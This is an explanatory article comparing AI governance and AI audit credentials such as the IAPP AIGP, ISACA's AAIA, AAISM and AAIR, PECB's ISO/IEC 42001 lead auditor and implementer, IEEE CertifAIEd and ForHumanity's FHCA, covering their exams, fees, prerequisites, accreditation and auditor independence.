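# The IAPP AIGP compared with other AI governance and AI audit credentials

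## What do AI governance and AI audit credentials certify?

The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification is for people who decide which AI systems an organisation may build or buy, on what conditions, and who is responsible for the results. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered the exam since April 2024. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, certifies people in AI audit (AAIA), AI security management (AAISM) and AI risk (AAIR). Private certifiers examine "lead implementers" and "lead auditors" on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to control its development and use of AI. The IEEE Standards Association runs an AI ethics programme, IEEE CertifAIEd. The charity ForHumanity examines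 people on audit criteria that its volunteers write, and those who pass become ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA).

AI governance and AI audit credentials have similar titles, but the work they cover ranges from drafting a company policy to judging whether another company obeys the law. Some certificates with these titles do not certify a person.

### Persons, management systems and products

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that something meets specific requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists products, services, processes, claims, systems and persons as things that can be certified. For AI, persons, systems and products matter most.

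A certificate for a person, such as the AIGP, is evidence of what that person knows or can do. Holders keep the AIGP when they change jobs, and it is not evidence about the AI that their employer runs.

A management system certificate is issued to an organisation. Auditors from a certification body check whether the organisation has the arrangements that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and whether its staff follow them. IEC (2025), ISO's partner in electrical and electronic standards, classes this as a third-party activity. Certification bodies must themselves meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). The audit covers how the organisation manages AI in general, so a company could hold the certificate and still deploy a system that works badly.

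Product certification applies to the AI system itself. For IEEE's CertifAIEd product certification, IEEE-authorised assessors evaluate a system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The City of Vienna has gone through this process. IEEE also certifies professionals under the same brand, so "IEEE CertifAIEd" means something different on a CV than on a piece of software.

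The phrase "ISO certified" can also mislead, because ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. A company that calls itself certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has had its management system audited, while a person who says the same has normally passed a private certifier's exam about the standard. No single organisation controls the title "ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor", so a reader of a CV needs to know which certifier awarded it.

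### Course certificates and personnel certification

*Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program*, from the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, a US body that accredits credentialing programmes, distinguishes two kinds of credential for people. A certificate programme teaches something and then tests whether participants learned it. Personnel certification tests knowledge and skills that candidates already have, however they acquired them, and its exam usually covers a broader field than a single course would. A certificate of attendance ranks below both and requires the holder only to have turned up.

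ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, describes a certified person as someone who has met the requirements "and continues to fulfil" them. A personnel certification lapses if the holder does not renew it, unlike a course certificate, which records a past event.

The third edition of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), came out in March 2026. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *ISO/IEC 17024:2012 Checklist*, a list of questions for assessors working with the previous edition, is the clearest guide to much of what a certifier must do. The certifier must first analyze the job to identify the tasks a competent person performs and the competence each task requires. It must then match the exam and any prerequisites to that analysis, involving experts and not letting any one interest predominate. Different sittings of the exam must be comparable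 in content and difficulty. Whoever decides whether to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined that candidate, and the certificate must state its scope and expiry date.

The standard does not set how hard an exam should be. It allows written, oral, practical and observation-based tests, so a multiple-choice exam can satisfy it. Conformity is good evidence that a certifier runs its exam fairly and has thought about what the exam measures. An employer still has to check whether the job the certifier analysed matches the one the employer wants done.

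The standard is strictest about certifiers that also teach. In the final draft of the new edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), offering both teaching and examining within one legal entity "constitutes a threat to impartiality". A certifier may still do both, but it must document the threat, keep its certification work independent of its courses, and accept equivalent training from elsewhere if it makes training a prerequisite. Under the 2012 edition, a trainer normally had to wait two years before examining a former student. The final draft sets no fixed interval but requires the certifier to show how it controls the conflict.

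This conflict affects the credentials compared here because their issuers teach as well as examine. More than 4,000 people had signed up for AIGP training before the exam opened, according to IAPP (2024). IAPP responds to the conflict by treating the exam as separate from the training, and warns on its *Certification* page that exam questions "do not correspond directly to training materials". PECB, a certifier based in Canada, likewise lets candidates sit its exam without taking its course, but its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* adds that attendance "can significantly increase their chances of successfully passing the exam". That may well be true, but it is in tension with the rule, in both the 2012 edition and the new draft, that a certifier must not imply that certification is easier for people who use a particular course.

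### What accreditation adds

A certifier can declare that it follows ISO/IEC 17024, but accreditation means that an outside authority has checked. PECB, for example, reports accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 from bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It holds separate accreditation for its certificate programmes under a different standard, ASTM E2659, which shows that certificates and certifications are distinct kinds of credential.

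Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. An issuer's accreditation may not cover all of its credentials, so the useful question for a certifier is whether its accreditation covers the particular credential. The IAPP lists four of its privacy credentials as accredited under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, and the AIGP is not on the list.

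Under the transition policy of the International Accreditation Service (IAS, 2026), one of PECB's accreditors, certifiers have until 27 March 2029 to move from the 2012 edition of the standard to the 2026 edition. After that date, accreditation to the 2012 edition will no longer be recognized internationally. The main addition in the 2026 edition applies to certifiers that use AI in their own work, for example to watch candidates during an exam. They must maintain human oversight, have experts validate the results, and tell candidates when they are dealing with AI.

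### Governing, implementing and auditing

Credentials also prepare people for different kinds of work. Governing AI largely involves making decisions, such as whether recruiters may run CVs through a language model, who approves an exception, and what happens when an applicant complains. Implementing a management system is a more bounded project, in which the implementer builds the policies, records and reviews needed to satisfy the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation can govern its AI without adopting the standard, but it then has no management system that a certification body could certify against the standard.

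Auditors should take none of these decisions. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria and reports how far the organisation fulfils them. ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation, and the final draft of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the standard numbered ISO 19011, sets out the usual classes:

- In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself, or hires someone to do so on its behalf.
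- In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a customer audits a supplier.
- In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a public authority.

Independence matters in all of them. People who review a control they designed tend to miss the same problems they missed while designing it. And an auditor who earns money or standing from the work under review has something to lose by finding fault with it. The standard example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 collected about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing its books and about $27 million for consulting. A harsh audit would have put the larger consulting fee at risk. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting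 to the listed companies they audit.

The independence rule is slightly looser for internal auditors, because a small organisation may have nobody who is fully independent. ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they audit "wherever practicable", and asks internal auditors who cannot be independent to make every effort to remove bias. An outside party deciding whether to trust a company has good reason to want a stricter standard.

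No personal credential can therefore make its holder independent, because independence depends on the particular engagement. An employee with a lead auditor certificate who audits their own employer is carrying out a first-party audit. The same person, working for a certification body, may be fit to carry out a third-party audit of a different company.

### Where the issuers come from

The differences between the credentials make more sense in light of who created them.

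The IAPP, founded in 2000, is a not-for-profit association whose members mostly run privacy programmes or advise on data protection law. Its president, J. Trevor Hughes, presented the AIGP at its launch as a way to "scale and professionalize the workforce" in AI governance. The AIGP resembles a privacy officer's qualification adapted to AI. Candidates need a grounding in how AI systems work and what harm they do, and must understand how current and emerging laws apply to them. The AIGP is meant for people in any industry and is not an auditing credential.

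ISACA began in 1969 as an association of electronic data processing auditors and later added certifications in security management and IT risk. Its AI credentials follow the same divisions and extend professions it already certifies, while the AIGP is meant to help establish a newer one.

PECB certifies people against a wide range of standards. Paired lead implementer and lead auditor credentials were common for other management systems, such as information security, well before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and the AI credentials follow the same format. Holders have closely studied one standard, learning either to implement it or to audit against it. Some competitors sell credentials with the same or similar titles.

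The IEEE Standards Association is the standards-writing body of IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers. Its four ethical criteria describe how a system should behave and how its makers should account for it, so the same framework can be used to certify products and to examine the professionals who work on them.

ForHumanity, a US non-profit charity, modeled itself on financial audit, in which a third party writes public rules and the auditor applies them without having drafted them or advised the client on compliance. Volunteers from many countries draft ForHumanity's criteria. The courses it opened in January 2022 began with a general introduction to independent audit, followed by courses on the UK's data protection law and its Children's Code, which covers online services that children use. The FHCA keeps that structure, and its holders qualify on one set of criteria at a time.

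### An example: a tool that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer buys an AI tool that reads applications and ranks the candidates. The purchase creates several kinds of work, and a different credential is aimed at each.

| Task | Credential aimed at it | Who would normally do it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy on when recruiters may rely on the ranking and who reviews rejections | AIGP | The employer's governance, legal or privacy staff |
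| Protect the tool and the applicants' data from attack and misuse | AAISM | The employer's security managers |
| Rate the risks of the tool and keep track of them | AAIR | The employer's risk staff |
| Check internally whether the controls on the tool work | AAIA | Internal auditors who did not design those controls |
| Build an AI management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 | Lead implementer | The employer's staff or a consultant |
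| Audit that system so that the employer can receive a certificate | Lead auditor | An auditor working for a certification body |
| Assess the tool itself against ethical criteria | IEEE CertifAIEd, at the level of lead assessor | An assessor whom IEEE has authorised |
| Audit the tool against a particular law | FHCA, for criteria that match the law | An auditor independent of both employer and vendor |

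The person who writes the policy could also lead the work on the management system, and in a small company probably would. Having that person audit the same work would defeat the purpose of the audit, and a consultant who built the system is no better placed to judge it than an employee. For products, the IEEE professional certificate shows that its holder understands the framework, while the lead assessor credential comes from a further practical course in conducting assessments.

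If the vendor holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the employer knows that an outside auditor found the vendor's management of AI in order, but not whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Finding that out takes an examination of the tool and its results, which the law requires in some places. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law names no credential that the auditor must hold, so an independent statistician with none of the certificates in the table could do the audit, but an FHCA holder who had helped to develop the tool could not.

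## What does the AIGP test, and how do ISACA's credentials differ?

The AIGP exam covers the whole field of AI governance at moderate depth, and anyone may take it. Each of ISACA's three AI exams covers the part of the field that matters to one profession, and candidates must already hold a certification that ISACA accepts.

### What the AIGP exam covers

The IAPP publishes a body of knowledge that lists everything the AIGP exam may cover and gives a minimum and maximum number of questions for each part. Version 2.1, which took effect on 2 February 2026, divides the 85 scored questions among four domains.

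| Domain | Scored questions | Share at the midpoint | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | 21% | What AI is and why it needs governance; an organisation's expectations; policies for the whole life cycle |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | 25% | Privacy law; other existing laws; AI-specific laws; industry standards and tools |
| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | 27% | Design and building; data for training and testing; release, monitoring and maintenance |
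| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | 27% | The decision to deploy; assessment of the system; control of its use |

For Domain I, candidates need to know what sets AI apart from other software and how an organisation can divide responsibility for it. Domain II covers older laws that also apply to AI, such as those on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and product liability, along with laws written for AI, such as the EU AI Act. Domains III and IV cover the life cycle of a system, with Domain III taking the developer's position and Domain IV the deployer's. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants would mostly need Domain IV, while the tool's vendor would mostly need Domain III.

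Domains III and IV together account for 42 to 50 questions, about half the score or slightly more. Domain II has about 17 questions on law, excluding those on standards and frameworks. That is a fifth of the exam's total, a smaller share than might be expected given the exam's origins in a privacy association.

Only three to five questions on the AIGP exam, worth at most 6% of the score, cover the frameworks of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO combined. An AIGP holder should know what ISO/IEC 42001 is for, but passing the exam is weak evidence that they could apply it clause by clause.

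The AIGP covers audit as one of several periodic checks on a system, not in a section of its own. Others include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A candidate should know why an organisation might commission an audit, but does not have to know how to draw a sample or collect evidence.

The AIGP questions mostly test the first four levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks. Those levels are remembering, understanding, applying and analysing, and the two above them are evaluating and creating. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) has three sample questions. One is about what makes an AI system explainable and another is about the main purpose of an impact assessment. Both need only recall and understanding. In the third, candidates pick three metrics out of five for monitoring a deployed model, which is closer to applying knowledge. Case studies add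 some analysis. Candidates don't have to draft a policy or carry out an impact assessment, although AI governance staff often do both.

### How the content has changed

The first body of knowledge came out before the exam opened and had six main parts. IAPP drew on specialists in privacy, law, ethics and computer science, and IBM staff commented on drafts. Doug Forman, the association's certification director, said the work went much faster than usual because so many people volunteered. Brenda Leong, who edited the curriculum, thought privacy professionals were well placed to take the exam because employers were already asking them to lead on AI. She also argued that privacy was a good starting point because AI models create risks similar to those in data protection.

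The April 2024 handbook refers to seven domains, which a February 2025 revision reduced to four. IAPP also updates 10–15% of each version of the exam in a typical year, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*.

Version 2.1 is a smaller revision, and IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page lists three changes. The part of Domain II on the EU AI Act now also covers AI laws passed by other legislatures. IAPP also added the word "system" where the text describes models, and added examples to clarify some topics. The first change matters most to candidates, since study material from 2025 may leave out laws that are now on the exam. People who passed earlier keep their certification without retaking the exam, so they have to learn about the newer laws through continuing education or at work.

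### Sitting the AIGP exam and keeping the credential

Candidates have two hours and 45 minutes to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, 15 of which are unscored. They may take a 15-minute break halfway through, but cannot return to the first half afterwards (IAPP, 2025). Some questions have several correct answers, and candidates must select all of them to get credit.

The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* say this does not mean answering 60% of the questions correctly. An exam development board decides how many correct answers a candidate needs after a trial period and a statistical analysis of the results, and IAPP sets that number at 300 on the scale. Because there is no minimum for each domain, a lawyer who does badly on AI development can make up for it on law. The certificate doesn't show this, but candidates receive a breakdown by domain, which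 an employer could ask to see.

The AIGP has no prerequisites. Under the AIGP handbook effective from April 2024, a first attempt cost $649 for members and $799 for others, and retakes cost $475 and $625 respectively (IAPP, 2024). The February 2026 study guide recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, though experienced people may need less.

To keep the credential, holders pay $250 for each two-year term or join the association for $295 a year, according to the FAQs. They must also earn 20 continuing education credits, every two-year term according to the handbook but every year according to the newer study guide. The handbook's rule is more detailed, but it is worth confirming with IAPP.

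Most activities earn one credit an hour. Holders can also earn up to seven credits per term for AI work such as drafting policies, serving on an ethics board, red teaming or auditing. Holders who don't earn enough credits or pay the fee may not claim to be certified until IAPP reinstates them. If the lapse lasts so long that IAPP revokes the certification, they have to pass the exam again.

### Who the AIGP is for

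IAPP's 2024 handbook recommends the AIGP to people in compliance, risk management and law, as well as data scientists, project managers, model operations teams and social scientists. These people have little training in common, and few would find all four exam domains familiar. The exam gives them a shared vocabulary.

IAPP has since studied who does this work. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published on 30 September 2026, draws on four years of IAPP surveys and on public job profiles collected between January and July 2026. It sorts AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Separate parts cover the executives who oversee AI governance and the professionals who carry it out. Casovan concludes that the work is spread across many roles whose responsibilities often overlap.

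This supports a broad exam, but it also makes it hard to tell from the AIGP whether someone is fit for a particular job. A product manager and an assurance specialist can both hold the certificate and be unable to do each other's work. The framework does not solve this yet. Casovan hopes that later versions will link the job profiles to education or to an outside skills standard, but thinks the market must mature first.

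### What ISACA's three exams cover

ISACA launched the AAIA in May 2025, the AAISM in August 2025 and the AAIR in April 2026. Each exam has 90 questions. According to ISACA (2025), the AAIA lasts two and a half hours. That is about 100 seconds per question, almost the same pace as the AIGP. The question counts below are ISACA's published percentage weights applied to 90 questions.

| Credential | First domain | Second domain | Third domain |
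|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | AI governance and risk: 33%, about 30 questions | AI operations: 46%, about 41 | AI auditing tools and techniques: 21%, about 19 |
| AAISM | AI governance and program management: 31%, about 28 | AI risk management: 31%, about 28 | AI technologies and controls: 38%, about 34 |
| AAIR | AI risk governance and framework integration: 37%, about 33 | AI life cycle risk management | AI risk program management |

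The remaining 57 or so questions on the AAIR come from its second and third domains. About a third of each exam is on governance, so ISACA's candidates study a good deal of what AIGP candidates study, but less law. The AAIA outline covers regulation in a single subtopic, along with ethics, standards and leading practices. In the AAISM outline, regulation is part of a subtopic that also includes industry frameworks and stakeholder concerns.

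The **AAIA** differs most clearly from the AIGP in its third domain, which tests skills that the AIGP exam barely covers. Its roughly 19 questions cover audit planning, testing and sampling, evidence collection, data analytics, and audit reports. Some of them are about using AI tools to do audits faster, not about auditing AI.

The other 71 questions are also written from an auditor's point of view. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 23 tasks, and 21 of them begin with "evaluate". For example, candidates evaluate whether an organisation has assigned ownership of AI risks or whether its controls work. The AIGP outline has more verbs like "establish" and "govern", which describe the work an auditor would later examine.

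Candidates for the AAIA need an active CISA (ISACA's certification for information systems auditors) or one of eight other audit and accounting credentials. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, those eight count only for people whose role focuses on IT audit or advice. At first the only alternatives to the CISA were the Certified Internal Auditor and the US Certified Public Accountant. Later in 2025 ISACA added the other six, which include accounting qualifications from Canada, Australia and Japan (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*).

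The AAIA exam cost members $459 in 2025, and applying for certification costs another $50. Holders must complete ten hours of AI education a year. That is 20 hours over two years, about what the AIGP handbook requires, but AAIA holders must also keep their original credential active. ISACA lets them count the AI hours towards its other certifications if the rules for those certifications allow it.

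The AAISM's largest domain covers security architecture, monitoring, and controls for data, privacy and safety. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists tasks such as designing security controls, handling AI incidents and planning for disaster recovery, so an AAISM holder would build many of the controls that an AAIA holder checks.

According to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, the AAISM is open only to people with an active CISM, ISACA's certification for security managers, or an active CISSP, the main certification of the security association ISC2. ISACA also recommends some experience assessing, implementing and maintaining AI systems. O*NET, the US government's occupational database, lists the AAISM as renewable every three years through continuing education.

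According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*, the first domain of the **AAIR** exam includes AI models and use cases, organisational processes, and who owns and oversees AI. The exam opened in English on 15 April 2026.

ISACA admits a much wider group to the AAIR than to its other two AI credentials. As of November 2026, it accepts 27 designations, including the CISA, CISM and CISSP, several accounting qualifications, a banking compliance certification and the Project Management Institute's risk credential. At launch, ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* also called for proven experience in IT risk or advisory roles. Holders must follow ISACA's continuing education policy.

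The AIGP is not on any of the three lists of accepted credentials, so someone whose only certification is the AIGP would have to earn another before moving on to ISACA's AI credentials. A CISA holder can go straight to the AAIA, the AAIR or the AIGP.

### Open entry or a prior certification

The AIGP has only its exam to establish that a person knows enough about AI governance. ISACA can assume that its candidates already know how to audit, manage security or assess risk, and test what AI adds to that work. The word "Advanced" in the titles of its credentials therefore makes sense as a label for a further step in an existing profession, and the questions need not be harder than the AIGP's.

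The main argument for open entry is that AI governance has no established profession to build on. If IAPP required a privacy or audit certification, it would exclude many of the engineers, lawyers and product staff who, according to its own research, already do the work. ISACA's chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, says in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) that project managers and IT managers who deal with AI governance also need specialised training, but many of them lack a credential that would qualify them for an ISACA AI exam.

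Because the AIGP has no work requirement, a graduate who studies well could pass without ever having worked in AI governance. IAPP's 2024 handbook describes the exam as a test of "professional competence and experience", but a multiple-choice exam can show only competence, and only in part.

A prior certification reduces this problem. The CISA, CISM and CISSP normally require about five years of relevant work, with some allowances for education or other credentials. Holders have usually dealt with reluctant managers and incomplete records, and those skills carry over to AI. ISACA can also spend 90 questions on AI because another exam has already covered the basics of the profession. ISACA says it limits the AAISM to CISM and CISSP holders for this reason, since the new credential is meant to supplement what they already know.

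But experience in auditing or security doesn't necessarily involve AI. An accountant with an IT audit role could earn the AAIA after a career spent on payroll systems. Employers can infer a fair amount about an AAISM holder's background from the required prior certification, because only two qualify, but much less about an AAIR holder's, because 27 do.

The rule may help ISACA sell its older certifications to AAISM candidates, since one of the two accepted credentials is ISACA's own. But a sales motive is a poor explanation for the AAIR's rule, since 22 of the 27 accepted designations come from other organisations.

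On balance, requiring a prior certification makes sense for audit, where the method matters as much as the subject and takes years to learn. It would make less sense for governance, where a good candidate might come from law, engineering or public policy. Employers who rely on the AIGP should get the missing evidence by asking candidates what AI decisions they have worked on and what happened.

### ISACA's planned governance certification

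ISACA is preparing a credential that would compete with the AIGP more directly. In October 2026, Maundrill reported that ISACA was accepting applications for the beta phase of an AI governance certification and planned to launch it in early 2027. Dimitriadis described the certification as "an umbrella" over the work of cybersecurity, audit and risk professionals. Maundrill doesn't give its name, domains or entry rules.

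How closely ISACA's new credential competes with the AIGP will depend largely on its entry rules. If ISACA again requires a prior certification, the new credential will mostly attract auditors, security managers and risk staff who want to move into governance, and the AIGP will remain the easier choice for lawyers and product managers. If ISACA opens the exam to everyone, the two will compete for the same candidates. The word "umbrella" and the design of the earlier three credentials suggest that ISACA will require a prior certification, but that is a guess until it publishes the rules.

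ISC2 also plans an AI security certification for the first quarter of 2027. It will require four years of relevant experience or one of six existing ISC2 credentials, according to *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026).

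## What do the ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE and ForHumanity credentials qualify a person to do?

The credentials from PECB, IEEE and ForHumanity each cover a particular set of criteria, while the AIGP and ISACA's exams each cover a field of work. None of these credentials lets its holder alone certify a company or an AI system. An organisation issues the certificate, and where a law requires an assessment, the law also determines who may carry it out.

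### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation that adopts it to first decide which of its AI activities the management system will cover. Its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI and, separately, how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also train staff, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

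Annex A adds 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it uses and why it leaves any out. The standard sets no minimum score for accuracy or fairness.

Each organisation chooses the scope of its own system, so a vendor could hold a valid certificate that does not cover the hiring tool it sells. Customers should read the scope on the certificate before relying on it.

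### PECB's exams and grades

PECB runs separate five-day courses for lead implementers and lead auditors, with an exam on the fifth day. The course price includes the exam and certification fees. People who skip the course pay $1,000 for the exam and $500 to apply for certification, according to version 1.3 of PECB's lead auditor handbook.

Under PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, last revised in July 2026, each exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and lasts three hours. Candidates need 70%, or 56 correct answers, to pass. They have about 135 seconds per question, roughly a third more than on the AIGP exam.

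The lead auditor exam is mostly about auditing. Sixty of its questions cover audit principles and how to prepare, conduct, close and manage audits. Another 12 cover the basics of AI and AI management systems, and only eight are specifically about the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Someone who already audits information security systems would probably find most of the exam familiar.

The lead implementer exam has five questions on the requirements themselves and 38 on planning and carrying out an implementation. Candidates need to know how to compare an organisation's current practice with the standard, draft an AI policy and prepare a Statement of Applicability. PECB classes more than half the questions on both exams as testing evaluation, a level above those that the AIGP mostly tests. But PECB applies that label to whole domains, so the label is only a rough guide to difficulty.

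Everyone who passes can apply for one of four grades, which differ only in the experience they require.

| PECB grade | Work experience | Part of it in AI | Project or audit hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional implementer or auditor | None | None | None |
| Implementer or auditor | 2 years | 1 year | 200 |
| Lead implementer or lead auditor | 5 years | 2 years | 300 |
| Senior lead implementer or senior lead auditor | 10 years | 7 years | 1,000 |

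Someone who has passed the lead auditor exam may therefore be a provisional auditor who has never audited anything. Even the 300 hours required for the lead grade are less than eight weeks of full-time work. PECB checks experience from a CV and two references, so employers who want to judge the quality of someone's audits should contact those referees or ask to see a redacted report.

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* page lists audit work that counts as experience, including drafting reports, following up on failures and leading a team. The certification scheme refers to management system audits in general, while the handbook calls the same requirement "AIMS audit experience", meaning audits of AI management systems. Candidates whose hours come from other kinds of audit may need to ask PECB whether those hours count.

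The rules for implementers are looser. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer* page lists 15 kinds of qualifying project work, most of which involve building or deploying AI, such as training language models or developing sentiment analysis. Only one, implementing AI governance and compliance programmes, closely resembles setting up a management system, so a data scientist could apparently earn the credential without having set one up.

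Certification lasts three years. In that time, lead implementers and lead auditors must report 90 hours of professional development, which can include training, private study, and project or audit work.

IRCA, the auditor register of Britain's Chartered Quality Institute, separates training from experience more clearly. Independent companies teach IRCA-approved lead auditor courses, and people who pass receive a course certificate. To join the register as lead auditors, they must apply separately with evidence of audits they have done. "IRCA-approved lead auditor course" on a CV therefore refers to training, and its closest equivalent at PECB is the provisional grade.

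### Why a lead auditor cannot certify an organisation

PECB's handbook states that PECB certifications "are not a license". A lead auditor can run the internal audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, audit a supplier for a customer, or apply to work for a certification body. The certification body must decide for itself whether the person is competent to audit, and it may require more than a PECB certificate.

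Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Their auditors first examine the organisation's documents and readiness, then return to check whether the system works in practice. The lead auditor reports the findings and recommends a decision but cannot issue the certificate. Someone outside the audit team must make the decision, so the auditor's judgement is reviewed. The certification body then audits the organisation at least once a year to check that it has kept its commitments, and recertifies it every three years.

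ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ensure that its auditors, and the people who review their work, understand AI systems and their risks. The body must also allow enough time to audit the organisation's use of AI. An organisation that only uses a chatbot should take less time to audit than one that develops medical software.

Certification bodies may not sell consulting on the management systems they certify. A lead implementer who helped to build a system should not take part in its certification audit, normally for at least two years. Lead implementers can prepare staff for the audit and help the organisation choose a certification body.

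### What IEEE's four criteria cover

IEEE CertifAIEd assessors look at a particular AI system and the people responsible for it. IEEE's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?* describes four areas.

Transparency covers the values developers build into a system and how openly they explain their choices. IEEE's detailed criteria require that users know when they are dealing with AI, can opt out and can challenge its decisions. Accountability means people and organisations remain responsible for the results, even if a system learns or acts autonomously. Privacy covers respect for people's private lives and public identities, including protection from surveillance and unauthorised profiling.

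The criteria for algorithmic bias aim to prevent systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes, but IEEE does not treat all bias as harmful. A developer may use a protected characteristic such as sex or race if it can justify doing so, explain the purpose and show that it considered alternatives. In medicine, for example, men and women may need different procedures. Developers must also retest a system before moving it to a new setting, so the vendor of a hiring tool tested on American applicants could not rely on those tests alone when selling it to a German employer.

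Assessors usually score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is normally a pass. Systems that could do more harm have to meet more requirements, and particularly risky elements may need a higher score to pass. Much of the evidence is documents from the developer, such as organisation charts, test results and logs, so an assessor needs to be good at spotting weak evidence, including poor tests that are well documented.

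Volunteer experts wrote the criteria, and IEEE states in its disclaimer that the criteria are not an IEEE standard. They have not gone through the consensus process that produced ISO/IEC 42001.

### From IEEE professional to lead assessor

Candidates start with IEEE's professional certification. IEEE asks for at least one year of professional experience using AI, although according to another of its pages, a year of project management is enough. Candidates take a course in person, online or by self-study, and then take an exam. The certification lasts three years.

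Unlike IAPP and PECB, IEEE does not let candidates pay for the exam alone. In 2026, non-members paid $649 for the certificate and exam and $799 for the self-study course, a total of $1,448. IEEE members paid $1,198 in total.

To lead assessments, certified professionals must also take the Practical Assessment Master Class, which costs $1,995. Participants carry out a mock assessment, playing both the lead assessor and a subject matter expert. They describe how a system will operate, identify the people it affects and the values at stake, and choose the relevant criteria. They then write a "Case for Ethics", an evidence-based argument that the system and its use are ethically sound.

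People who complete the master class earn the lead assessor credential. One lead assessor's *Certificate of Recognition* from IEEE is valid for two years and authorises the holder "to conduct profiling and assessment" under the scheme.

Under IEEE's earlier route, candidates who had passed the exam submitted a "Case for Competence" to a panel, which scored it and interviewed them, according to IEEE's training brochure. This review does not appear in the current steps. A mock assessment is better preparation than a written exam alone, but new lead assessors can now qualify without having assessed a real product, so clients have reason to ask how many products an assessor has assessed.

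### Licensed assessments and certified products

Lead assessors who want to use IEEE's logo on their own assessments need a licence, which costs new lead assessors $999 a year. With the licence, they can assess a product and submit it to IEEE's registry with the label "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE calls this "a basic review" and says it does not meet the requirements for product certification.

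| | Licensed assessment | Product certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the product | A licensed lead assessor | Authorised assessors, then an independent certifier |
| What the company receives | An "assessed with" label and a registry entry | A certificate, the CertifAIEd mark and an entry in the certification registry |
| IEEE's listed fee in 2026 | $499 a year per assessment | $2,999 to upgrade from a licensed assessment, less the registry fee |

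Full certification has four phases. First, the company and its assessors agree on the scope. Second, they draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, considering 26 values such as dignity and fairness, to determine which of the four sets of criteria apply. Third, the company collects evidence for each criterion and compiles the Case for Ethics. Fourth, an authorised certifier reviews the case and decides whether to issue the mark.

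The certifier's review is necessary because the assessors work closely with the developer. According to IEEE, they give feedback on the evidence and help the developer strengthen its documents. This makes the assessors partly responsible for the case they are assessing. A licensed assessment has no comparable second review, so a buyer should give the "assessed with" label less weight than the certification mark.

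### ForHumanity's exams for each law or scheme

All candidates for the FHCA begin with a course called Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems. It covers ForHumanity's terminology, the roles in an audit and the general parts of its audit manuals. Candidates then study a particular certification scheme and take an exam on it. The options include schemes for the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act and India's data protection law, as well as a general scheme for AI governance.

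FHCA titles can be confusing because ForHumanity teaches a scheme for New York City's hiring-tool law and separately runs a five-week course on employment tools in general. The general course covers more than 65 uses, from job searches to dismissal. Students earn an FHCA from it only if they already hold one in general AI governance or the EU AI Act. Everyone else receives an "expert" certificate.

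FHCA holders commit to continuing education and a code of ethics. ForHumanity's course descriptions do not require a minimum number of audits, so in this respect the FHCA is closer to PECB's provisional grade than to its lead grade.

ForHumanity divides the work of an audit among several parties. The auditee, the organisation responsible for the AI system, must comply with the criteria and supply the evidence. It may hire a pre-audit service provider to help it prepare. The auditor defines exactly which system is under examination and tests it against the criteria, and a certification body issues any certificate. FHCA holders can work as auditors or pre-audit service providers, but not as both for the same client.

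The law may further restrict the certification body's role. Under UK data protection law, for example, only an accredited body can issue an official certificate, and it must use criteria the regulator has approved. Passing ForHumanity's UK data protection exam does not qualify an individual to issue one.

### BABL AI and New York's hiring-tool audits

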